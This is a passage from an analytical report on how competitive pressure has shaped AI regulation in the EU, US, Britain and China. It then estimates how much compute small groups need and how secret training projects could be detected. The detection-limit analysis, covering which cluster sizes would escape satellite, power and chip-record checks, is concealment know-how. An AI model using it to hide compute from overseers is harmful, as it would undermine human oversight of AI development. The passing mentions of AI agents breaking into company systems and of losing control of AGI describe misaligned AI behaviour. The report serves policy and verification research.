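The European Union looks like the clearest case. In 2024, Mario Draghi, a former Italian prime minister and former head of the European Central Bank, published a report on European competitiveness. The report named the AI Act among the laws that created uncertainty and risked shutting European companies out of innovation, according to Board Agenda's *Draghi calls for a pause on EU AI Act* (2025).

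A year later, in *Mario Draghi in Brussels*, Draghi (2025) told a conference that China had become an even stronger competitor. He wanted to pause the AI Act's next stage "until we better understand the drawbacks" (quoted in PYMNTS, 2025). That stage covers *high-risk* systems, such as software that sifts job applicants or controls a medical device. He had no such complaint about the Act's first rules, which banned the most harmful uses of AI.

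In November 2025, the European Commission proposed a set of amendments called the Digital Omnibus. According to Morrison Foerster's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI*, the amendments were meant to make Europe more competitive by reducing paperwork. The part on AI became law on 27 July 2026, six days before many of the duties for high-risk systems were due to begin. It delayed the duties for hiring, credit and similar systems from August 2026 to December 2027, and those for AI inside regulated products from August 2027 to August 2028.

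So far this follows the expected steps, but the law itself, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), gives a different reason for the new dates. The technical standards were late, and so were the national authorities that would enforce the duties. A company can't show that its hiring software meets an unfinished standard, and this would have been a problem even without competition from China.

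Lobbying played a part too. In *AI omnibus a necessary pause to enable real simplification* (2026), the trade association DIGITALEUROPE claims to have led industry calls for simpler AI rules since early 2025. SGH Warsaw School of Economics (2025) said the Commission was open to a delay because of heavy lobbying and fear of falling behind the United States and China. These two causes are hard to separate, because lobbyists appeal to the fear of falling behind.

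The late standards would probably have forced some delay anyway, but they don't explain everything in the Omnibus. Mondaq's *The AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) describes a weaker duty to train staff, less information to register, and lighter requirements for companies with up to 749 employees. The late standards also don't fully explain the length of the delay. According to Lewis Silkin's *The EU Digital Omnibus* (2025), the Commission had proposed to start the duties once standards and other support were available, with a maximum delay of 16 months. Lawmakers chose fixed dates instead, which makes planning easier but gives makers of hiring software the full 16 months even if the standards are ready sooner.

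Europe kept some duties in place, and companies that make general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, got no general reprieve. The Commission has been able to fine them since 2 August 2026, according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026). The Omnibus also strengthened enforcement by letting the Commission's AI Office inspect companies and charge them up to 5% of their average daily turnover for as long as a violation continues, according to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

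The EU mainly relaxed its rules for banks, employers and manufacturers. If it had wanted to build frontier AI faster, it would have started with the rules on general-purpose models, so its choice suggests that it worried more about European companies' costs than about a race to superintelligence. It also had little to gain from easing the duties on frontier developers, since most of them are American.

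Raposo (2026), who thinks the AI Act demands too much of high-risk systems, calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* and argues that the EU only gained time. On this view, competitive pressure has delayed the EU's rules more than it has changed them.

### Washington and the states

American officials have used the competitive argument more openly. At an AI summit in Paris in February 2025, Vice President JD Vance warned that excessive regulation "could kill a transformative industry just as it's taking off", as Abiri reports. Vance also cautioned European governments against working with authoritarian regimes on AI.

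President Trump revoked his predecessor's 2023 executive order on AI, which had required developers to tell the government about their largest training runs and safety test results. His administration called the requirements "onerous" and a threat to American technological leadership. On 27 January 2025, after the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model, Trump's AI adviser David Sacks wrote that R1 showed the president had been right to revoke the order.

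Rivalry with China was part of the justification for the repeal from the start, but Sacks cited DeepSeek as evidence of China's progress only after Trump had repealed the order. Trump had also campaigned on repealing it. The change of government therefore explains the repeal better than anything DeepSeek did.

In September 2026, after AI agents had broken into several companies' systems, Trump said the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", CBS News reported. Days later, he and six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies promised internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee to oversee safety, according to the Associated Press and Forbes, but the accord is voluntary and no court can enforce it. The administration's refusal to slow down probably helps explain why it settled for promises. Still, the accord didn't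 replace any comparable binding federal duty, so it slightly increased oversight from almost none.

The states have been much less receptive to the argument. California's transparency law for frontier developers took effect in January 2026, and New York's follows in January 2027. Since January 2026, Illinois has barred employers from using AI in ways that discriminate against workers.

Supporters of a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws warned in 2025 that the United States would otherwise lose to China. The Senate removed the moratorium from a budget bill by 99 votes to 1, as Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) recounts. Senators had several reasons for that vote, including protecting their states' powers, and fear of China did not outweigh them.

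Trump then tried to do something similar without Congress. In December 2025 he ordered the Justice Department to create a task force to challenge state AI laws, and made states with "onerous" laws ineligible for some federal broadband money. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) notes that the administration still had no statute supporting these efforts by the end of November 2026.

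Colorado retreated in May 2026. While Elon Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department were suing over its 2024 AI Act, the state replaced the act with a law that relies mainly on notices. The privacy group EPIC complained that the new version dropped many important safety and testing requirements. Connecticut's governor, by contrast, signed a broad AI law even though the technology trade group CCIA asked him to veto it. CCIA objected that companies would face different rules in each state, a complaint about cost that would apply even without a foreign rival.

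Congress may now go further than the president wants. Democrats won both chambers in November 2026, and Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) cites an exit poll in which 56% of voters called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor in their vote.

The main House proposal, the FRONTIER Act, covers only developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. At the speeds used earlier, that would take 100,000 H100 chips about a month. The July version would have barred states from adding new duties on developers to disclose risks, hire outside auditors or report incidents. An outline that one of the bill's sponsors released in November would preserve state laws that protect people more strongly. The bill's future is uncertain because neither Democratic majority is large enough to override a veto without Republican votes.

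The speed of AI development can also be an argument for regulation. At a December panel, the Utah Republican Doug Fiefia opposed a proposal to override state laws for three years. He said that "three years is a lifetime in AI" and that states would be unable to respond to new dangers in the meantime (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*).

Fear of China has even produced new restrictions. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes a push by both parties for stricter controls on chip exports. These controls reduce American chipmakers' sales, but politicians who want to win the race with China can support them because they hope the controls will hurt China more.

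### Britain and China

Britain's governing Labour Party promised in 2024 to introduce binding rules for the few companies that develop the most powerful models. The Guardian reported in June 2025 that ministers had delayed the legislation in favor of a more comprehensive bill. The government's AI update of September 2026 still listed no bill on frontier AI.

Abiri attributes Britain's delay to worry that overly prescriptive rules would scare off investors. A dispute over whether developers can train models on copyrighted work also complicated the legislation. The Guardian reported in February 2025 that ministers wanted to align themselves with the Trump administration. If that was an important reason for the delay, Britain is the best example here of one government holding back because another had loosened its rules. But Britain was following an ally whose investment it wanted, and it had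 no lead in frontier AI to defend against China.

In his post about DeepSeek, Sacks complained that the American order had held companies back without asking whether China would do the same, and added "Obviously not". But China does have binding rules. Since August 2023, companies that offer generative AI to the public have had to file details of their algorithms, pass security assessments and follow "core socialist values". Abiri cites Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh's finding that an assessment delayed Baidu's chatbot, ERNIE Bot, by about six months.

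Chinese officials seem to feel competitive pressure too. The final 2023 rules dropped the draft's requirement that every service get a licence in advance, which Abiri reads as part of an effort to keep domestic companies moving quickly. By March 2025, 346 services had completed registration. He concedes that outsiders have to infer the government's motives from public statements and changes to drafts, because it deliberates in secret. The government also kept its strict controls on content, so it loosened the rules only where this didn't threaten its political priorities.

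China does regulate its AI companies, but the rules apply to products for the public and deal largely with what those products say. A Chinese laboratory could train a dangerous model and keep it private without breaking them. So American officials can reasonably doubt that China would restrict frontier research if the United States did.

### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Companies face the same choice as governments. Anthropic, for example, had promised to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards for its models. In February 2026, Semafor reported that the company had dropped this promise from its safety policy and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors.

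This resembles the result in Roussel and colleagues' model, where a country that is ahead has much more reason to pause than one that is level with its rival. But frontier developers are often close together. If every company pauses only when it has a significant lead, and no company has one, then none will pause, however dangerous the models become. A company also has to guess how large its lead is, because its rivals keep their best models private for a time.

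Anthropic could change its promise on its own, whereas the EU took eight months to turn a proposal to postpone its rules into law. A voluntary pledge is therefore a weak protection against competitive pressure. But companies can stop without a pledge, as OpenAI briefly did after the Hugging Face attack.

### How little these laws restrict research

Most of these laws govern products, or make developers disclose what they are doing:

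| Rule | Who it covers | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| EU rules on high-risk AI | Companies that sell or use AI for purposes such as hiring and credit | Manage risks and control quality |
| EU rules on general-purpose models | Companies that supply such models in the EU | Document the model and summarize its training data; assess serious risks if the model is among the largest |
| California and New York frontier laws | Large frontier developers | Publish safety plans and report serious incidents |
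| China's 2023 rules | Companies that offer generative AI to the public | Pass security assessments and control content |

None of these laws forbids training a frontier model. Even the EU's new ban on AI that makes sexual images of people without their consent applies to selling and using such systems, and it explicitly leaves developers free to build the underlying capability.

A California bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024 came closer to restricting development. It would have required developers, before they began training a very large model, to have a way to shut it down. Newsom signed the milder transparency law a year later.

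We therefore have no example of a government abandoning a real restriction on AI research because of competition. Governments that postpone a rule on hiring software would presumably be even more reluctant to close their leading laboratories. But a government loses little protection against catastrophe by postponing such a rule, so we can infer little from the delay about how it would act if it thought a disaster was likely.

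### Abiri's case against deregulation

Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, accepts for the sake of argument that countries are racing, and asks whether dropping safety rules would help them win. He thinks this strategy depends on three assumptions: that a temporary speedup produces a lasting lead, that safety rules slow developers significantly, and that getting ahead makes a country safer overall. He rejects all three and argues that each country's attempt to get ahead leaves every country less safe, which he calls "mutually assured deregulation".

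On the first assumption, Abiri points to how quickly Chinese models caught up. On Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare models' answers, the best American model's lead over the best Chinese one shrank from 9.3% in January 2024 to 1.7% in February 2025. On MATH, a test of mathematical problems, the gap fell from 24.3 percentage points to 1.6 over roughly the same period. Yet private AI investment in the United States was almost 12 times China's in 2024. Abiri explains that developers publish many of their models, researchers take their knowledge with them when they change jobs, and training a model to the same capability keeps getting cheaper.

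These numbers make the lead look smaller than it is. Once the best models get nearly every question on a test right, their scores have to be close, even if one model is far better at harder work. Chatbot Arena measures which answers people prefer, which has little to do with how well a model can break into a secure network. Abiri is right that leads are short, but the cyber tests described earlier suggest that even a few months' lead can be valuable.

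Abiri argues that regulation need not slow companies down, using examples from other industries. Britain's financial regulator runs a *regulatory sandbox*, where some companies test new products under its supervision, and it authorized those companies 40% faster than usual. In the United States, the median review time for new drugs fell from 26.6 months to about 9.9 months after Congress reformed the process in 1992 and later years.

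Neither example shows that safety rules place little burden on companies. The companies in the sandbox may have been stronger than the others to begin with. The drug reforms let the regulator charge companies fees and hire more reviewers, so they show that a well-funded regulator can work faster. Even so, a ten-month review would last longer than a typical lead in AI. Abiri acknowledges that badly designed rules can be very expensive. He cites the Dodd-Frank Act, the American banking law passed after the 2008 financial crisis, which raised banks' costs by more than $50 billion a year.

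Abiri is more persuasive on security. Weaker oversight leaves a country's own people more exposed to AI-assisted cyberattacks and biological weapons, and makes it more likely that developers will lose control of AGI. Some advocates of racing reply that democracies must build AGI first so that it has democratic values. Abiri answers that the first country to build it may not remain the only one that has it. Meta's LLaMA model leaked online in March 2023, and outsiders soon built their own versions. Others argue that safety researchers need access to the newest models. Abiri replies that regulators can allow research under controlled conditions, as biologists did in 1975 when they met at Asilomar, California, and set containment rules for recombinant DNA experiments.

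Someone who defends racing could accept much of this and still oppose a unilateral ban. A country with a four-month lead can spend one month on a safety test, keep most of that lead, and perhaps avoid a disaster, but a full stop could soon erase the lead. Abiri doesn't claim that one country should stop alone.

Abiri describes countries' leads in AI as short. This weakens the case for one country restricting research alone, because a country with a short lead can delay dangerous AI only briefly. He wants countries to agree on limits that they can verify. Such an agreement would avoid this problem if inspectors could find the projects that break the limits.

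## What a small group needs to advance AI

Inspectors can find a secret AI project only if it needs something they can look for. In 2010 McGinnis thought people could do AI research in a garage. Whether that is true today depends on what a small group is trying to do. It might want to find a new method (such as a cheaper way to train models), reproduce a capability that a leading developer already has, or overtake the leading developers.

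Advancing AI takes compute, skilled people, data and usually an existing model to build on, but the amounts vary widely with the kind of advance. A group with eight good AI chips can invent methods and adapt published models, but it can't train a frontier model from scratch within a human lifetime.

### Finding a new method

*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) lists 36 innovations used to train two well-documented open-weight models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Some change how a model is built, some improve its training text, and others make better use of the chips. Barnett added up the compute for all the experiments in each innovation's original publication.

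Researchers developed around half of the innovations with fewer than eight H100-equivalents, or around 10²¹ FLOP, according to the summary in Scher's *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026). Most people own less hardware than that, but Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of that size.

An H100 performs about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, so eight of them need 10²¹ / (8 × 4 × 10¹⁴) ≈ 310,000 seconds, or 3.6 days, for 10²¹ FLOP. The same calculation gives the other times in this table:

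| Total compute | Example | 8 H100s | 100 H100s | 10,000 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10²¹ FLOP | Upper limit for about half of Barnett's innovations | 3.6 days | 7 hours | 4 minutes |
| 10²³ FLOP | A typical innovation from 2024 | 1 year | 29 days | 7 hours |
| 10²⁴ FLOP | Barnett's projection for a median innovation in 2028 | 10 years | 290 days | 3 days |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | The FRONTIER Act's threshold for a training run | 990 years | 79 years | 290 days |

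The transformer, the design behind nearly all of today's language models, is one of the advances that took little computing power to develop. Its inventors trained their models in 2017 on one machine with eight chips, which together were less than a tenth as fast as a single H100. Eight H100s could repeat all the experiments in their paper in about three and a half hours.

But the innovations that took little compute are mostly old. All eight innovations from 2024 took more than 10²¹ FLOP, and seven took more than 6 × 10²², which would take eight H100s at least seven months. Among innovations that took a significant amount of compute, the amount grew about 2.5-fold a year, while the computing power a dollar could buy grew only about 1.3-fold. Barnett also found hardware figures for only 23 of the 36 innovations, and for none of the ones from 2024.

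It isn't clear how much of this growth was necessary. Researchers may run bigger experiments simply because they have more chips, and they would economise if they had to. But Barnett counted only published experiments, so he missed failed attempts and much of the later work showing that an idea still helped in large models.

Nine of the 23 innovations with hardware figures used more than eight H100-equivalents at once. Seven of those nine are methods for spreading training over many chips. A group with eight chips would struggle to develop these methods but would also have little use for them.

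Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where researchers have drafted an international agreement to halt the development of superintelligence. His result complicates any plan to enforce a halt by limiting compute. He concludes that such limits alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically, and that governments would need other measures too.

A small group may find it harder to get the right people than the right chips. Scher, who works at MIRI, estimates that thousands or tens of thousands of researchers are relevant to frontier AI. A secret group needs only a handful, but they have to be willing to break the law. Scher guesses that if governments made frontier research a crime, total effort would fall to 1% to 10% of its earlier level, though he calls this speculative.

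Some of these researchers work outside large companies. In Barnett's list, 29 of the innovations came from industry and seven from universities. The academic ones include FlashAttention, which makes a central step in the transformer much faster and took less than 10²¹ FLOP to develop. So McGinnis's garage claim is partly right about inventing methods, or at least was until recently.

### Methods that pay off only at scale

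A new method helps a small group less if it mainly benefits large models. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tested how common such methods are in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. They defined a method's gain, f, as the FLOP the old method needs to reach some level of performance divided by the FLOP the new one needs.

Researchers trained small language models, changing one component at a time. Most changes gave less than a twofold gain. All the changes together, including the move from an older design called the LSTM to the transformer, gave a 7.9-fold gain. Multiplying the separate gains would have predicted a 21.7-fold gain, so the improvements partly overlap.

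The transformer's advantage grew with scale. An LSTM needed about eight times as much compute as a transformer to reach an easy target, and 29 times as much to reach a harder one.

An example with invented numbers shows how this happens. Suppose the old method's error is proportional to C^−0.06, where C is compute, and the new method's error is proportional to C^−0.08. To match the old method's error at C, the new method needs compute proportional to C^(0.06/0.08) = C^0.75. The gain is therefore proportional to C/C^0.75 = C^0.25. With a million times more compute, the gain is about 32 times as large.

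Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated their measurements to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, a typical amount for a notable model in 2023. They estimate that methods at that scale had become about 3,360 times as efficient as the LSTM. On a logarithmic scale, 88% of this gain came from the transformer and Chinchilla scaling, the finding that developers should increase training data as fast as model size. For models trained with only 10¹⁶ FLOP, the decade of progress increased efficiency perhaps 20-fold.

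Extrapolating from small experiments to large ones is a weak point. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* points out that the LSTM experiments used less than 10¹⁷ FLOP, far below the scales at which Gundlach and colleagues draw their main conclusions. The experiments also didn't test better data or the later stages of training. But Scher notes that industry researchers also report many ideas that work in small experiments and then disappoint in large ones.

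Barnett counted each innovation equally, regardless of its value. The two most valuable were the transformer, which was developed on a single machine, and Chinchilla scaling, whose experiments took about 10²³ FLOP, or a year's work for eight H100s. A small group could therefore invent something as important as the transformer, but it would get only part of the benefit and might not realise what it had found. A large developer abroad could get the full benefit if the idea leaked or the group published it.

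### Reproducing a known capability

The cheapest way for a small group to reproduce an AI capability is to download a model that already has it. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, explains that a developer may need 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train a frontier model, but that a cluster of a few chips can run it. The weights of the largest open-weight models take up about a terabyte, which fits on an ordinary external hard drive. A group that downloads one of these models skips training, the most expensive step, and starts only months behind the leading companies.

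A small group can then train the model further for its own purposes. This has generally taken much less compute than the original training, but Barnett warned in 2025 that the difference might not last because developers were spending more on later training.

Training a comparable model from scratch is far harder. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) reports that DeepSeek-V3 took 2.788 million chip-hours to train, about an eleventh of what Meta used for its largest Llama 3.1 model, which performed no better. Some people doubt DeepSeek's figure, but even if it is right, training would have taken 57 days on the company's 2,048 chips and would take 40 years on eight of them. These times exclude the research that came before training. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (2025), by the company's own engineers, presents the model as evidence that smaller teams can compete, but a team with 2,048 data-centre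 chips is small only compared with other frontier developers.

Data is a smaller obstacle than it used to be, because researchers publish large, carefully filtered collections of web text. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, tested how much these collections helped by training small models, using up to 10¹⁹ FLOP, with different combinations of methods and data from 2019 to 2025 that anyone can download. Better data made training 12 times as efficient over the period, while better methods made it 3.7 times as efficient.

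Leading developers also have data that a small group can't download. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions of dollars on data, including simulated tasks that models practise on. A group can partly make up for this by distilling a stronger model. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the capabilities of the model it learned from, with about 3% of the training compute. But distillation requires access to the stronger model, and it mainly passes on what that model can already do.

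### How quickly the requirement falls

If algorithmic progress cuts the compute needed for a known capability by a factor of r every year, that compute falls a hundredfold in ln 100 / ln r years. Researchers disagree widely about r.

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, estimated a factor of about 3, using models from 2012 to 2023. They assumed that all developers have equally good methods at any given date. Epoch AI, which helped produce the estimate, now says this assumption is clearly false and could have made progress look much faster or slower than it was. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) collects two other estimates, one of about 3 and one of about 4. The higher one is a guess by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive.

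Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put results from 38 tests on a single scale of capability and related each model's score to its training compute, F:

capability = k × ln F + b

Here k measures how much extra compute helps, and b measures the quality of the methods and data. Comparing models of different sizes that Meta had trained in the same way gave an average k of 0.168. Among leading models, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a fixed capability fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6, each year. This result is very sensitive to k. One family of Meta models gives a factor of 4 and another gives 20, and the full range runs from 1 to 50.

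The highest estimates come from MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025). For each level of capability, it fits a line through the models from 2023 to 2025 that reached that level with less compute than any earlier model. The median line gives a factor of 16 per year, and a weighted average gives 60, but the weights are subjective and each line is based on few models. MIRI forecast a factor of about 20 for the following year, with an 80% chance that the true figure would be between 2 and 200.

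Epoch AI's best guess is 10, with an 80% chance that the true figure lies between 2 and 50. At the other extreme, Patel and Han found that methods and data together improved efficiency only 1.57-fold a year in their small models. The table shows how long each rate would take to reduce the compute for a fixed capability:

| Yearly fall in compute | Source | Hundredfold fall | Thousandfold fall |
|---|---|---|---|
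| 1.57x | Patel and Han | 10.2 years | 15.3 years |
| 3x | Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues | 4.2 years | 6.3 years |
| 6x | Ho, Denain and colleagues | 2.6 years | 3.9 years |
| 10x | Epoch AI | 2.0 years | 3.0 years |
| 16x | MIRI, median | 1.7 years | 2.5 years |
| 60x | MIRI, weighted average | 1.1 years | 1.7 years |

If the compute needed for a capability falls a hundredfold from today's 10²⁶ FLOP, a group with 100 H100s could reproduce it in about 290 days. After a thousandfold fall, a group with eight H100s could do it in a year. If the faster estimates of this decline are right, a very small group could reproduce today's frontier capabilities before the end of the decade.

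The faster rates probably exaggerate what a small group gains. For small models, Gundlach and colleagues put the total improvement between 2012 and 2023 at less than a hundredfold, or no more than about 1.5-fold a year. That is close to Patel and Han's figure, although the two teams measured different things. A group with eight H100s can perform 10²³ FLOP in a year, well above the scale of either team's experiments, so the right rate for it may be between the slower and faster rates. Neither team tested distillation, which would speed up progress.

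These rates also include apparent gains that come from using a few old ideas at greater scale. A group that can't increase its compute doesn't get those gains. Gundlach and colleagues show that one series of ever-larger models can appear to gain 63% in efficiency every year compared with an LSTM, and nothing compared with an ordinary transformer.

### Why a small group stays behind the frontier

While a small group catches up with today's frontier, the leaders advance further. They can also use every published method, and they keep adding chips. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the training compute of notable models has grown 4.1-fold a year.

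Suppose a group can use 10²³ FLOP a year and the leaders use 10²⁶. If efficiency improves tenfold a year, the group reaches today's frontier in three years. But if the leaders' compute keeps growing 4.1-fold a year, it will be 69 times as large by then, and their advantage will have grown from 1,000-fold to 69,000-fold, even if the group's methods are equally good. The group's methods would probably be worse, since companies keep many of their best methods and data private.

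This is somewhat reassuring for a government that mainly fears losing its national advantage, because a garage project is very unlikely to overtake a rival country's leading laboratories. It is less reassuring if the government fears catastrophe, because a capability that is enough to start a pandemic remains dangerous even when someone else has a better model. However, defenders would have had several years to prepare with stronger systems.

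If only one country halts AI research, foreign developers will continue to improve and publish their work. A secret group in that country would stay behind them but could keep using what they publish. Under a worldwide halt, the leading developers would stop advancing, so a patient secret group could in principle pass them, but it would have few new methods, data or models to borrow.

### AI researchers and scattered chips

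AI systems that can do research could make up for a small group's shortage of skilled people. Scher points out that they are easy to copy and much harder to detect than human researchers, particularly if they are small enough to run on consumer hardware. Barnett adds that such a model could produce rapid algorithmic progress just by running, without a large new training run. He therefore wants governments to stop people from creating these models, instead of trying to control everyone who might run one.

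The group would still need compute for experiments. If it had eight chips, it would have to divide them between running AI researchers and testing their ideas. If Gundlach and colleagues are right that the benefits of the most valuable methods appear only at scale, the group might soon have far more ideas than it could test.

Economists and AI researchers disagree about whether the whole field faces a similar limit. Epoch AI describes a model in which better AI does more research, which produces better AI. If the return on research effort is above a certain threshold, progress keeps speeding up. Otherwise, it fizzles out. Published estimates of that return fall on both sides of the threshold. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) argues that a shortage of data would slow this process but not stop it. Even if progress did speed up, large developers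 would have the same kind of automated researchers and thousands of times more chips to run them on, so a small group would become more capable but might not narrow the gap.

A group could also spread training over many sites. Developers normally put the chips for a large training run close together because the chips constantly exchange data. Researchers are working on methods that need less communication, and Barnett warns that these could let someone carry out one large run on many small clusters, each below the size that officials monitor.

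Spreading chips across many sites would make a project easier to hide, but the project would still be large. To match 10,000 H100s, it would need 1,250 sites with eight chips each, even if it lost no efficiency by spreading them out. A state or a wealthy company might manage to obtain all those chips and find people to maintain them, but a few individuals would not.

### Scherer's view, ten years later

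*Regulating Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Scherer, 2016) gave four reasons why governments would find it hard to regulate AI before it causes harm. AI research could be *discreet*, because it needs little physical infrastructure, and *diffuse*, because dozens of people in different places can work on one project. It could be *discrete*, because people can design the parts of a system separately without planning to combine them. Finished systems could be *opaque*, so that outsiders can't see which features are dangerous.

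Scherer still thought regulation could work, given the growing role of large corporations, and proposed an agency to certify safe systems. Anyone who sold or operated an uncertified system would be strictly liable, meaning they would have to pay for any harm it caused even if they hadn't been careless.

He was right about the corporations. He was also right that people would design the parts separately, since Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 combine ideas from universities and companies in at least seven countries. The word "discreet" still describes much of the work on new methods, and it describes the use of a downloaded model even better than it did in 2016. But it no longer describes frontier training, which now takes tens of thousands of chips.

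His proposal also works best for companies that operate openly. A company that wants customers has a reason to seek certification, and it has assets to lose in a lawsuit. A secret group would not apply for certification, and a court could hold it liable only after the harm was done, which would be of little use in a catastrophe.

### How compute thresholds erode

*The Closing Window* describes how governments might restrict AI development with a compute threshold. They would ban training runs above it, move large clusters into monitored data centres and restrict research that undermines the threshold. This would work only if advanced models require a large cluster and any model that someone can train below the threshold is safe.

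Algorithmic progress weakens both conditions. Suppose that a dangerous model takes slightly more than 10²⁵ FLOP to train, and that a government sets its threshold there. Three years later, the same model would need:

- about 4 × 10²³ FLOP if the requirement falls threefold a year, which would take eight H100s nearly four years;
- 10²² FLOP if it falls tenfold a year, which would take them 36 days;
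- 5 × 10¹⁹ FLOP if it falls 60-fold a year, which would take them about four hours.

The last result is hard to believe, which is a good reason not to extend MIRI's highest estimate over several years. Epoch AI has a similar doubt about its own figure. Tenfold progress a year implies a millionfold gain between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, which came out almost six years apart, and the differences between their designs don't seem large enough to explain it. Better data may account for much of the remaining gain.

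A government can keep lowering its threshold, but Barnett thinks this would probably become unworkable if a single consumer chip could train a catastrophically dangerous model. He also considers algorithmic progress almost impossible to reverse, because governments can't make people forget a published method.

The threshold could fail in other ways. Developers can make some models more capable by letting them work longer on each problem, and a limit on training doesn't cover that compute. Someone might also discover an entirely new approach to AI that needs far less training.

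Barnett concludes that governments would probably also have to restrict some research if they wanted to hold AI back for more than a few months. How soon they would need to do so depends heavily on how fast the compute needed for a fixed capability falls. At the slowest rate he cites, threefold a year, it falls 1.7-fold in six months, compared with almost eightfold at the fastest rate, 60-fold a year.

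Limits on compute might themselves slow the erosion. Gundlach and colleagues argue that if the biggest gains come from methods that work only at scale, researchers with fewer chips will have trouble finding those methods as well as using them. But Barnett's list of innovations that required little compute suggests that a good deal of progress would continue anyway. If a country acted alone, its limits would also apply only to its own researchers, and foreign discoveries it couldn't control would still require it to keep lowering its threshold.

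## How secret AI projects could be found, and which would be missed

A government that lowers its compute threshold as AI methods improve has to look for smaller and smaller clusters. Below some size, it can't tell them from ordinary computers. That size depends on what its investigators can observe and how hard a cluster's operators try to hide it.

Most research on finding secret AI projects is about international agreements, under which each state wants to know whether another is cheating. A country that restricts AI research on its own only needs to find projects on its own territory, because projects abroad don't break its law. Within its territory it can demand electricity records, question suppliers and send inspectors into buildings, but its residents have rights that limit how it can search.

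The table compares a secret programme run by a state, a company that continues frontier training after a ban, and a group of ten people with a few chips:

| What investigators can check | State programme | Company | Group of ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buildings, power and heat | Good evidence of a large site, unless the state hides it well | Good evidence of a large site | Almost nothing |
| Chip sales and records | Gaps in the totals for a whole country | Invoices, deliveries and rental records | A few purchases among millions |
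| Money and hiring | Little, since the state controls the budget | Accounts, loans and job offers | Little, unless an outsider pays |
| Published work | Experts who suddenly stop publishing | Products that are better than they should be | Papers or boasts, if members want credit |
| Insiders | Often thousands, under tight control | Often hundreds, who can resign and talk | Ten, who probably trust each other |

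### Buildings, power and heat

Nearly all the electricity that goes into an AI chip comes out as heat, and a large data centre needs bulky equipment to get rid of it. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, used this to estimate how small a site can be before investigators lose sight of it. They work for the Existential Risk Observatory, an organisation concerned with threats to human survival. For sites that nobody is trying to hide, their estimates are roughly these:

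| Size in H100-equivalents | Steady power use | What an observer would see |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 megawatts (MW) | Large water-cooled chillers, unusual for a building of that size |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers, which are harder to tell from those on other buildings |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | No noticeable cooling equipment, and a site that fits in a 12-metre container |

They conclude that investigators could find most sites with at least about 10,000 H100-equivalents if nobody concealed them. If someone tried to conceal them, they think investigators could not rule out hidden sites with 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, although a site at the top of that range would be difficult to hide.

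The figure of 10,000 relies on a single open study, for which Joshua Clymer wrote a program that picks out data centres in satellite images. The program found every data centre in his sample that used more than 10 MW and missed all four of the smaller ones. Four is a very small sample, and Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that the study shows only that detection is possible at 10 MW, not that smaller sites would go undetected. Intelligence agencies have better images and other sources, and they don't publish what they can find.

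Even so, a detection limit of 10,000 chips is high for a government that wants to stop dangerous training. An investigator relying on satellite images could miss a cluster the size of DeepSeek's 2,048-chip one, even if the owner made no effort to hide it. The draft agreement by MIRI researchers would require monitoring of any cluster above 16 H100s, a threshold about 600 times lower than the detection limit.

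Electricity records can help find smaller sites. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025) estimates that 100,000 H100s use about 130 MW. At that rate, 10,000 would use 13 MW, a little more than in the table. Few data centres are that large. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate that 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide use more than 10 MW, and 10,000 to 30,000 use more than 0.1 MW.

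Officials could visit every data centre in the first group. The second group would be harder to inspect, because they would first have to distinguish the data centres from other businesses. The United States alone has millions of medium-sized commercial electricity customers, and a steady load of 0.1 MW doesn't stand out among them. A project with eight H100s would use about 10 kilowatts, roughly as much as a home charger for an electric car.

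Governments can also use sensors that pick up vibration, noise or electromagnetic signals. These have to be close to the site, so they can help confirm a suspicion about a particular place but can't be used to search a whole country.

A satellite image doesn't show what a data centre is doing. If the law allows companies to run existing models but not to train new ones, the same data centre could switch from legal to illegal use from one day to the next. To tell the difference, inspectors would need access to the chips or to someone who works with them.

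### Chips, money and published work

Records of chip sales cover much more of the world's computing power than images of buildings do. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of an estimated 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. It had matched only 15% of the chips to sites, though it was looking just for large sites.

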